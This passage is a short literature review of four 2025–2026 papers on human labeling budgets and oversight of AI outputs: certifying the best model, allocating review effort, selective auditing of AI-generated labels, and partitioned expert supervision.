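Several papers address narrower versions of the question. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calculates a minimum number of labels for certifying which of several finished models is best on a fixed set of items. An organisation can calculate this minimum before collecting any labels. A budget below the minimum is too small whichever items are labelled, and a budget above it may still be too small.

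In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye and Lyu (2026) divide a given budget among tasks while learning where the AI's predictions need the most correction. In two comparisons, their method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% and 4.5% fewer human labels.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which AI-generated labels a person should check. The method controls the error rate without requiring the AI's stated confidence to be accurate, and its tests include judging the political leaning of news articles.

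*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's performance on tasks that no single expert can judge in full. An expert may still be able to rule out one answer, and the estimate combines many such partial judgements. The paper's guarantees hold for a finite number of judgements, but they concern the accuracy of the estimate and do not limit how many of the system's later decisions people would have to check.
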